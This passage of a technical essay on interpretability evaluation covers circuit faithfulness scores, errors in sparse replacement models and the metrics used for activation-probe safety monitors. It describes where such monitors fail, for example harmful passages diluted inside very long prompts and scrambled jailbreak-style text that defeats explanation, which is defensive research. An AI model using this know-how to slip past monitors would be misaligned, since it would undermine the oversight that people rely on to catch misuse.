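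Wu's team concludes that a complete circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because the number of templates is unlimited. Some evidence points the other way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit searches on three language models after changing the data in different ways. When they paraphrased the prompts, pairs of circuits shared about 80% of their combined connections on average. The average was only 56% when they instead redrew the original prompts with replacement, a standard way of imitating a new sample. They searched for circuits using whole datasets, which may hide differences that are visible in circuits for single prompts.

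Two circuits can also have different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task, using groups of prompts with rarer or more common tokens. The 75 circuits they found looked specialised by frequency, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism until someone runs each circuit on the other's prompts, as Wu's team did with the senators and the teachers. These findings don't refute Wu's result, because Bayat Makou's team varied the tokens but not the template.

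The circuits' scores also depended heavily on which connections the test kept. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Published scores can therefore miss failures that the stricter test reveals.

### An objection: extreme scores from tiny denominators

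The main argument against taking extreme per-prompt scores at face value also comes from Wu and colleagues. They measure the full model's behaviour on a prompt as the change in its preference for the correct answer when the corrupted prompt is replaced with the clean one. Call this change D, and let C be the corresponding change for the circuit. Their score is

unfaithfulness = |1 − C/D| = |C − D| / |D|.

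A perfect circuit scores 0, and a circuit with no response to the change scores 1. There is no upper limit.

For one agreement template in GPT-2 small, the team found a separate circuit of about 800 connections for each prompt. Most of the circuits scored well, but the one for prompt number 78 had an unfaithfulness of about 20. Averaging over prompts cannot explain this poor score, because the search used only that prompt. Strangely, the circuit's unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as the team added more.

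A larger circuit should copy the full model better, so a score that gets hundreds of times worse is suspicious. In this task the preference is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the gap |C − D| cannot exceed 2. The score divides this gap by |D|, so it can reach 80 only if |D| is 0.025 or less. This means that changing the noun from singular to plural barely affected GPT-2's preference on this prompt. The good score at 31 connections was probably a coincidence, since a crude circuit can happen to match the full model on any single prompt.

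A small denominator produces a high ratio only if the gap doesn't shrink in proportion. Wu's team found that it generally doesn't, and proposed a mechanism called selective contribution scaling. Their method gives each connection a share of D. When they compared prompts with weak and strong behaviour, most of the difference came from the connections with the largest shares, while the many minor ones contributed about the same amount in both. A circuit keeps the major connections and drops the minor ones, so what it leaves out stays roughly constant while D varies.

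Suppose the connections in the circuit contribute 0.800 on one prompt and 0.040 on another, and the connections outside it contribute −0.035 on both. The full model's behaviour is then 0.765 on the first prompt and 0.005 on the second. The circuit is off by 0.035 on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 0.05 on the first and 7 on the second.

The correlations in the study mostly fit this account. Prompts with a small |D| tended to have higher unfaithfulness but a smaller gap, on all three tasks and in two models. Exceptions included a template with only 11 prompts. On greater-than, the gap rose with |D| and then fell, so the team excluded the prompts with the largest |D| when checking that trend.

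### Why such a ratio has a heavy tail

The problem is not specific to one prompt or one circuit. Write G for the gap |C − D| and R for the ratio G/|D|. The ratio exceeds a threshold t exactly when |D| is less than G/t, so

P(R > t) = P(|D| < G/t).

Assume that D varies smoothly from prompt to prompt, with a probability density f that is continuous and positive at zero. The chance that D falls within a small distance δ of zero is then about 2 × f(0) × δ. Let g be the average gap on prompts for which D is close to zero. For large t,

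P(R > t) ≈ 2 × f(0) × g / t.

Doubling the threshold only halves the chance of exceeding it. This tail is heavier than the one in the earlier Pareto example, which had an index of 1.5 and a finite mean. Each tenfold range of ratios (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on without end) adds the same amount to the mean, so the true mean is infinite.

The derivation requires the numerator g to be finite and greater than zero. If the gap shrank in proportion to |D|, the ratio would stay bounded and there would be no heavy tail. If it shrank like the square root of |D|, the tail would fall off like 1/t², giving a finite mean but infinite variance. Selective contribution scaling matters because it keeps the gap from vanishing when D does.

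For IOI, the usual score divides by GPT-2's logit difference, and published figures allow a rough estimate of how often that difference is near zero. Wang and colleagues found that it averages about 3.55 and that GPT-2 gives the wrong name the higher logit on 0.7% of prompts. A normal distribution that fits both numbers has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, elsewhere put the standard deviation at around 30% of the mean, or about 1.1, but with a normal distribution that narrow, the wrong name would have the higher logit on only about one prompt in 2,300. The wider estimate is therefore better near zero, the range that matters here.

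If a circuit's logit difference were too high by exactly 1 on every prompt, its errors would have no tail, but some of its scores would still be extreme. With the wider estimate, P(R > t) is about 0.027/t, so one prompt in 370 would have a score more than 1,000 percentage points from the ideal 100%, and one in 3,700 would be off by more than 10,000 points. Miller and colleagues reported a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent for the IOI circuit. One would expect such outliers from the formula, so they are not evidence of catastrophic failure.

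### What the objection leaves standing

A few tiny denominators don't explain the ordinary variation that Miller's team found. The interquartile range covers the middle half of prompts, so a few extreme values cannot widen it much. For the hypothetical circuit that is always off by 1, the range would be about 17 percentage points. Miller's team measured ranges of up to 50 points, so on typical prompts the real circuits are off by amounts that either vary a good deal or are well above 1.

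Wu's team describes the variation between prompts as largely benign, which seems right for extreme ratios. But the gap can be large even when the denominator is small. An unfaithfulness of 80 could come from a gap of 0.04 and a denominator of 0.0005, or from a gap of 0.8 and a denominator of 0.01. The first gap is trivial, but the second is large on a scale where the maximum is 2. The correlations show that the harmless case is more common, but they don't establish which case applies to a particular prompt.

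The objection does not apply to the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because KL divergence does not divide by the size of the full model's behaviour. KL is high only when the circuit gives very little probability to an output that has non-negligible probability under the full model. When the full model puts nearly all its probability on one output, as it does for many IOI prompts, a high KL value indicates a serious mismatch.

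KL divergence can also exaggerate failures because it has no upper limit. Suppose the full model gives two words probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the circuit gives the second word only 10⁻³⁰. The error is 0.63 nats, though the circuit has misplaced just 1% of the probability. If the full model instead gives 90% and 10% and the circuit gives 50% each, the circuit has misplaced 40%, but the error is only 0.37 nats. Most of the error in the first case comes from the circuit's probability being 10⁻³⁰ rather than, say, 10⁻⁶, though both are negligible.

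### Checks that separate real failures from artefacts

The simplest check is to report the gap in logits or probabilities, before any division. For the prompt about Stephen and Jacob, the published lists give a lower limit on this gap. GPT-2's logit for "Stephen" is at least 3.4 above its logit for "Jacob", while the circuit's is at least 6.6 below. The gap is therefore more than 10 logits, and the denominator is far from zero. The full model's odds are at least 30 to 1 for Stephen, and the circuit's are more than 700 to 1 for Jacob.

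Another test is whether the circuit changes the model's most likely answer. Méloux and colleagues use the share of prompts where this happens as their main error score. It averaged 44% for circuits found on redrawn prompts and 15% for those found on paraphrased ones. Neither tiny denominators nor tiny probabilities can account for these disagreements. In their experiments this share was highly correlated with the mean KL divergence, but on a single prompt the divergence can be large without a changed answer, or small with one. The greater-than circuit had mixed-pair errors above 5 nats without a change in the top answer. On a matched pair with an error of only 0.60 nats, it followed the year 1520 with 21, where GPT-2 preferred 30. Both answers are acceptable, so interpreting a changed answer requires checking what it changed to and how close the full model was to a tie.

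A bounded distance avoids the problems of both. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

total variation = ½ × Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|.

This distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no words in common, and equals the share of probability that the circuit has misplaced. It is 0.01 and 0.40 in the two examples above, which puts them in the more sensible order. However, it hardly distinguishes a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. That could matter if the rare word is dangerous, so it is better to report this distance alongside KL divergence than in place of it.

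Even a large gap with a changed answer may come from the corrupted prompt. Running the same clean prompt with several corrupted ones can reveal this, and the design with 1,000 of each already provides the data. One could average each clean prompt's errors over all the corrupted prompts, and each corrupted prompt's errors over all the clean ones. If an error persists whatever the corrupted prompt, the circuit is probably missing something needed for that clean prompt. The clean prompt about Erica and Justin appears among the ten worst with four different corrupted prompts, which suggests this kind of failure. The seven docstring failures share one corrupted prompt but involve seven different clean ones, so a researcher would do better to start by examining what that corrupted prompt adds.

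## On which inputs do sparse replacement models go wrong?

A replacement model swaps approximations into many layers at once, while a circuit leaves much of the full model in place, so small errors have more chances to build up in a replacement model. Published tests of replacement models report almost only averages, and no one seems to have run a search like the one uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran for circuits, which covered a million prompt pairs. However, several studies identify kinds of input with larger errors, and others explain how a good average can hide them.

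### How errors build up across layers

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. A cross-layer transcoder also reads the residual stream at each layer and computes a set of feature activations, most of which are zero. It then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

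predicted output at layer ℓ = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ),

where a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k and W(k→ℓ) is the matrix through which those features write to layer ℓ.

The transcoder is trained only on inputs from the full model, but in the replacement model only the first replaced layer receives the correct input. Its output is slightly wrong, which alters the input to the next layer. These errors carry through to later layers, whose features also have to work with activations unlike those in their training data. Ameisen and colleagues call the comparison of final outputs a "hard" evaluation because an error at any point can severely degrade the result.

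The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and used an average of 88 active features per token. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in 2024, had an error of 21.7% and used an average of 235. Small losses at each layer would be enough to explain why the 18-layer replacement model matched the top token only half the time. The model has 17 MLP layers, and if each replacement independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 would preserve it 0.96^17, or 50%, of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the scale.

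*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three tests that together can reveal compounding errors. The first replaces a single MLP with a transcoder. The second replaces every MLP but gives each transcoder the full model's activations as input, and the third lets the errors propagate from one transcoder to the next. Transcoders that computed exactly what the MLPs compute would score about the same on all three tests, so a large gap between the scores is a sign of unfaithfulness even if one score is good.

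Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only late layers kept performance close to the original model's, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image lowered it. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of reproducing the early processing of image patches.

Errors also compound when researchers change an activation on purpose. The effects of the change in the full model and the corrected replacement model drifted apart over later layers, much more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as potentially catastrophic. The divergence was worse for larger dictionaries, even though these have lower reconstruction error. The experimental set-up may partly explain the problem, because the corrected model does not rescale activations as the full model does.

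### Correcting the errors on one prompt

The correction terms for a single prompt are called error nodes. For each layer and token position, the error node is the full model's MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. If an MLP outputs 5.0 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error node is the missing 0.8. Adding it makes the total correct on that prompt but doesn't explain where the 0.8 came from, and the error would be different on another prompt.

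Error nodes measure how much the transcoder leaves out on each input. Ameisen's team traces how strongly each feature and error node influences the output, directly or through other features. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. Their completeness score gives partial credit, based on how much of the input to each important feature is accounted for. On "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. The team computed graphs for 260 text excerpts but mainly reports averages. The spread of scores would show how often the transcoder misses most of the computation.

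In one published example, the replacement model failed almost completely. Researchers gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled letters and mixed capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. They note that the poor reconstruction is unsurprising because the prompt is very unlike ordinary text. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text deliberately, so a safety team may need explanations for such prompts.

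A graph can also be uninformative when reconstruction is good, because the method copies the full model's attention patterns without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but leaves out how the model determined that B was correct.

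Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are successes. The transcoder did not necessarily fail on the other three quarters, since "satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement and missing attention circuits account for some of the disappointments. The researchers conclude that their method would very likely miss important computations, and that finding no problem should therefore only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

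### Rare words and unfamiliar text

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a limited number of features, and training allocates them where they most reduce the average error, which favours common inputs. In ordinary web text, some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 one token at a time, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and measured how well a widely used set of sparse autoencoders reconstructed the resulting activations. In each of the three layers they plotted, the error was lower for more common tokens. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens, probably because rare pairs often consist of common tokens. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

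Their remedy is a lookup table that supplies a baseline vector for each token, which leaves the features free to represent context. This gave the same average reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features, but the average doesn't show whether rare tokens gained the most. Single tokens are also an artificial test, and the error is measured in the activations, so a large error may not change the model's output much.

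*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on text from outside the training data. The autoencoders and the eight-layer language model they were applied to were both trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Unfamiliar inputs activated more features and often had larger reconstruction errors, plausibly because the autoencoders have no feature for an unfamiliar pattern and have to approximate it by combining many others.

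The model is tiny and its training data very narrow, so the size of this effect may not carry over to large models. But its direction matches the result for the scrambled malware request. Anyone running the full model can compute the reconstruction error and count the active features on every new input, and could treat an unusually high value of either as a warning not to rely on the explanation.

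### Errors on individual tokens

The most detailed study of per-token errors is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They took 300 excerpts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations for each layer they tested in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They predicted the squared length of the reconstruction error from a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activation, which explained 70% to 95% of the variation between tokens across autoencoders. This worked much better than predicting the error from the token's identity, so the difficulty of reconstruction depends on context as well as on the token.

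Large errors also tended to occur on the same tokens regardless of dictionary size. Engels's team could predict a larger autoencoder's errors well by multiplying a small one's errors by a constant. Enlarging the dictionary therefore lowers the average error, but mostly the same contexts remain the hardest.

The team split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. Both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove it.

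These results suggest that one could flag hard inputs in advance, but they do not establish how well that would work for the worst ones. The test tokens came from the same collection of text as the tokens used to fit the prediction, so a prediction that works well on them may still fail on a scrambled prompt.

Errors of equal length can also affect the output differently. In a 2024 experiment by Gurnee, discussed by Engels and colleagues, inserting an autoencoder's reconstructions into a model raised its loss more than random changes of the same size did. This difference disappeared in follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. The original comparison probably made the autoencoder look unusually harmful because models are fairly insensitive to changes in arbitrary directions.

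Gurnee's experiment is still useful because it showed how KL divergence was distributed over tokens. The reconstructions shifted the whole distribution upwards, so the higher average was not due to a few outliers. The excess KL divergence varied greatly between tokens but did not correlate with how common the token was. The larger reconstruction errors that Dooms and Wilhelm found for rare tokens may therefore not cause larger errors in the output.

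Few recent papers publish distributions of this kind. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces the MLP and attention layers of a chess model. For every layer, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times the average length of the activation, and the replacement explained more than 60% of the variance. Both figures are ratios of averages over randomly sampled data, so they cannot show whether the replacement does equally well on a routine opening and an unusual endgame.

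*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that its replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the full model's top token 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of prompts, since Ameisen's team excluded tokens that were easy for their model. The 2026 test used 50 prompts for each stage of the task. If one prompt in 500 caused a serious failure, a set of 50 would include no such prompt about 90% of the time.

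The researchers use the 98.7% figure to rule out a poor replacement as the reason they found no circuit for one part of the task in this model. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because a replacement can match the full model's outputs without containing its circuits. They also averaged the KL divergence over only the 100 highest logits, which leaves out differences among less likely tokens.

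*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) breaks the average down by the length of the activation vector. It compares a standard sparse autoencoder, which chooses features by their inner product with the activation, with versions that use the cosine of the angle between them. Unlike the cosine, the inner product grows with the activation's length. Both types explained the same share of variance overall, but on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard autoencoder failed while the cosine versions still did better than guessing the average activation. The researchers attribute the failure to features that respond to long vectors almost regardless of content and take up most of the limited number of active features. When they tested how well a few features could detect particular concepts, the cosine version had a 14.6% advantage despite the equal average score.

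### When one direction dominates the score

Long vectors can distort variance explained in another way. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Most of the variance can then lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). A replacement model that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

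Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate the size of this effect. The derivation starts by splitting each activation and each error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let V₁ be the variance along PC1 and V₂ the variance in all other directions, and let E₁ and E₂ be the corresponding average squared errors. Then

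fraction of variance unexplained = (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂).

Now let w be PC1's share of the variance, w = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). The same fraction can be written as

fraction of variance unexplained = w × (E₁ / V₁) + (1 − w) × (E₂ / V₂).

The two ratios on the right are the fractions unexplained along PC1 and outside it. The overall score is their average, weighted by variance. Delisle and Tan found that the error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total, so the first term is almost zero. Dropping it gives

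fraction unexplained outside PC1 ≈ overall fraction unexplained / (1 − w).

The usual score therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the variance. The factor is 10 if w is 90% and 100 if it is 99%. In the models measured, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1, an understatement of about 890 times. The problem is smaller but still substantial in other models:

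| Model | PC1's share of variance | Approximate understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 890 times |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 32 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 28 times |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 15 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 4.6 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 3.3 times |

Variance explained is thus an average over directions as well as tokens, so it can hide failures on ordinary tokens as well as rare ones like the earlier failure in 10,000. The stand-in may miss much of the content on ordinary tokens, and a tail quantile of the total error over tokens could fail to show this too, because PC1 would still account for most of the variation in each activation.

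In some models, the problem comes mainly from a few token positions. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%, which would leave an understatement of more than 300 times. Reporting the score with and without PC1 therefore works for any model, unlike dropping the first token. Published autoencoders have the problem too. In Gemma Scope 2, the fraction unexplained outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the overall fraction. In other published sets, normalising the activations substantially reduced the effect.

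The missing third of the remaining variance is not necessarily a third of what the model uses. PC1 itself matters, since massive activations help give attention heads a token to attend to when there is nothing useful to retrieve, and some of the other variance may have little effect on the output. To address the distortion, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on activations with PC1 removed, then added PC1 back to the reconstructions. For Qwen, this reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9%. Inserting the new autoencoders damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less, so at least some of what the standard ones missed was relevant to the output. In the other models, the error outside PC1 fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%.

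Massive activations also distort a common measure of a feature's importance, the rise in loss when researchers remove it. A standard autoencoder often builds PC1 from dozens of features that each point partly in other directions. These other parts normally cancel out, but removing one feature leaves some of them uncancelled, and the model's loss rises sharply. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder on GPT-2 from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A small penalty on large feature activations raised the share of the top 50 that matched from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and reconstruction quality by less than 1%. A large effect from removing one feature can therefore be an artefact of how the autoencoder happened to divide up PC1.

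### Two scores for one GPT-4 autoencoder

Measuring the effect on the model's predictions avoids the weighting by variance, but the choice of baseline can still make the result look better than it is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. But with the reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

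Both figures describe the same autoencoder. Zero ablation of the residual stream removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text, so the loss becomes very high and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. For example, if the loss is 2 nats for the full model and 12 with zero ablation, recovering 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18 with the autoencoder. Language-model loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If ten times as much computing lowers it by roughly a tenth, the extra 0.18 nats cancels most of that gain.

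For this reason, Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison by computing power, which doesn't depend on an ablated model.

Neither score shows how the damage varies between tokens. The comparison by computing power is a better measure of the overall damage from using the stand-in, but it is no better for detecting rare failures. That comparison also covers reconstructions at only a single layer, so the errors had little opportunity to compound.

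### Correct outputs by the wrong steps

Even a per-token error of zero can be misleading, because the replacement model may reach the right output by different steps than the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a Boolean toy model with hand-set weights, which makes this easy to check because the model's exact steps are known. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second layer checks whether both pairs differ.

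The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but it never used any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of all four input variables and wrote the final answer directly, much like a lookup table.

The difference appears under intervention. Suppose both pairs differ, so the correct answer is 1, and a researcher erases the first layer's result for a and b before the second layer uses it. The full model's answer changes to 0, but the transcoder's answer stays at 1 because nothing in it depends on that result. The transcoder's worst-case error across all 16 inputs is zero, yet using it to predict the effect of this intervention would give the wrong answer.

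The training objective encourages such shortcuts. To discourage unnecessary features, Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that increases with the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's output vectors for all layers. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when one feature computes something in an early layer and writes it to several later ones than when separate features represent each step.

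Cross-layer transcoders are designed to show a signal as one feature when several layers of the full model strengthen it, and this is sometimes the correct description. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer, making the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph omits. If the full model also has this reinforcement, the shorter graph gives the wrong mechanism.

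Memorised text has produced more serious disagreements. Google's Gemma-2-2B continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT License, a standard software licence, with "sell". The explanation from per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for words about selling. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and its prediction changed similarly on a licence they had invented. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features and connected the answer mostly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had simply memorised the text.

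The intervention supports the explanation based on general verb features, but not conclusively, because nobody knows every step Gemma uses here. If the model relies on general grammar, it should behave sensibly on a reworded licence, whereas a model that had only memorised the text might not. The choice of transcoder can therefore change what we expect on new inputs, even when both transcoders reproduce the familiar text.

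A transcoder can also memorise something that the full model has not. In the absolute-value example from the first section, the transcoder developed a special feature for a list that recurred in its training data. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. He found that a transcoder memorises an input only if the input recurs in its training data and training rewards sparsity, since using one feature for the whole list is sparser than using three separate ones. Memorisation gets stronger as the input recurs more often and training rewards sparsity more.

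A simple example shows how such a feature could fail on other inputs. Suppose it adds the first three numbers in the list, subtracts 2 and, if the result is positive, outputs it in all three positions. For the memorised list, which is the most common input and begins 1, 1, 1, it correctly gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each position. For a list beginning 2, 2, 2, which is outside the training range, it gives 6 − 2 = 4 when the correct value is 2.

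Olah suggests comparing the two models' Jacobians, the tables of slopes that describe how each output responds to small changes in each input. On the memorised list, each output of the full model depends only on the number in the same position, whereas the datapoint feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three numbers. Penalising this difference during training largely removed the memorised feature, although some neighbouring features remained distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where neurons often take part in several features. The comparison is also useful as a test without retraining, because two models that give the same output on an input but have different slopes there will give different outputs on some nearby inputs.

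## What do a probe's average scores leave out?

Averages can hide a probe's failures even though its errors have no heavy tail in the strict sense, since the error on each input is 0 or 1. AUROC, the usual headline score, averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Many probes also average over the tokens of an input, and researchers then average the results over test sets that may have little in common.

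### AUROC averages over thresholds

Lowering a probe's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. Let R(u) be the recall at the threshold where the false-positive rate is u. AUROC is the average of R(u) over every rate from 0 to 1:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ R(u) du.

AUROC averages a probe's true-positive rate over all false-positive rates. This gives the same number as the share of harmful-harmless input pairs in which the probe scores the harmful input higher. Half of the range covers false-positive rates above 50%, where a monitor would flag most harmless traffic. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

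Suppose a probe scores 0.1% of harmless inputs above every harmful input and the other 99.9% below every harmful input. A random harmful input then outscores a random harmless one 99.9% of the time, so AUROC is 0.999. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful input also flags that 0.1% of harmless inputs, so recall is zero at every false-positive rate below 0.1%. Another probe might score 70% of harmful inputs above all the harmless ones and the other 30% below them. Its AUROC is only 0.7, but it can catch 70% of harmful inputs with no false alarms.

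AUROC does guarantee some recall, much as a low mean limits how common large errors can be. Recall never exceeds R(u) at rates below u, and never exceeds 1 above it, so AUROC is at most u × R(u) + (1 − u). Rearranging gives

R(u) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / u.

An AUROC of 0.98 guarantees 60% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, but no recall at rates of 2% or below. A guarantee of 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate requires an AUROC of 0.999.

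The ranking of real monitors can also change at low false-positive rates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Reflection AI's Beam model with three language models that judge the text. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless security requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, while the language models had 0.948 to 0.957. But all three language models scored higher than the probe when the average covered only false-positive rates below 10%.

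*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) found a similar reversal in a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training the probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. In a version aimed at 5%, recall fell from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this kind of training is not a reliable fix.

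Reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate avoids the problem, provided the test set has enough harmless examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report recall at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples, where a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

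The share of a probe's alarms that are genuine depends on how common harmful inputs are, as well as on the probe's recall and false-positive rate. If ten in a million conversations are harmful, a probe with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches about ten harmful conversations and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be genuine. For half of its alarms to be genuine in the million conversations, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

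Balanced test sets are common. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used six of them to test probes for conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as it processed synthetic conversations. AUROC averaged more than 0.91 over the six sets, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither would be good enough alone if false alarms directly affected users. A larger share of the alarms would be genuine than in the example above, because high-stakes conversations are surely more common than ten in a million.

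The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. Alfano's team set a threshold that flagged at most 1% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.09% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, which would mean about 900 false alarms per million sessions. It flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations from one supplier of cybersecurity prompts.

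### Averages within one input

Most probes compute a score for every token and then combine, or pool, these into one score for the input. With mean pooling, the score of an input with n tokens is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sⱼ is the score of token j. If an input of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of ten, and each of the ten scores higher by an amount d than a harmless token would, S rises by 10d / 10,000, or a thousandth of d. The probe may recognise the passage perfectly at the level of tokens and still raise no alarm.

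Max pooling uses the highest token score, so a short passage counts in full however long the input is. But every harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens:

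S = Σ exp(aⱼ) · sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ),

where aⱼ is a second learned score that sets how much token j counts. If aⱼ is higher by 5 for the ten harmful tokens than for all the others, they get 13% of the total weight in the 10,000-token input, compared with 0.1% under mean pooling. In an input of 900,000 tokens, they get less than 0.2%. A probe trained on short inputs may therefore learn weights that are too weak for long ones.

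Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long prompts filled out with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling method | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
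|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

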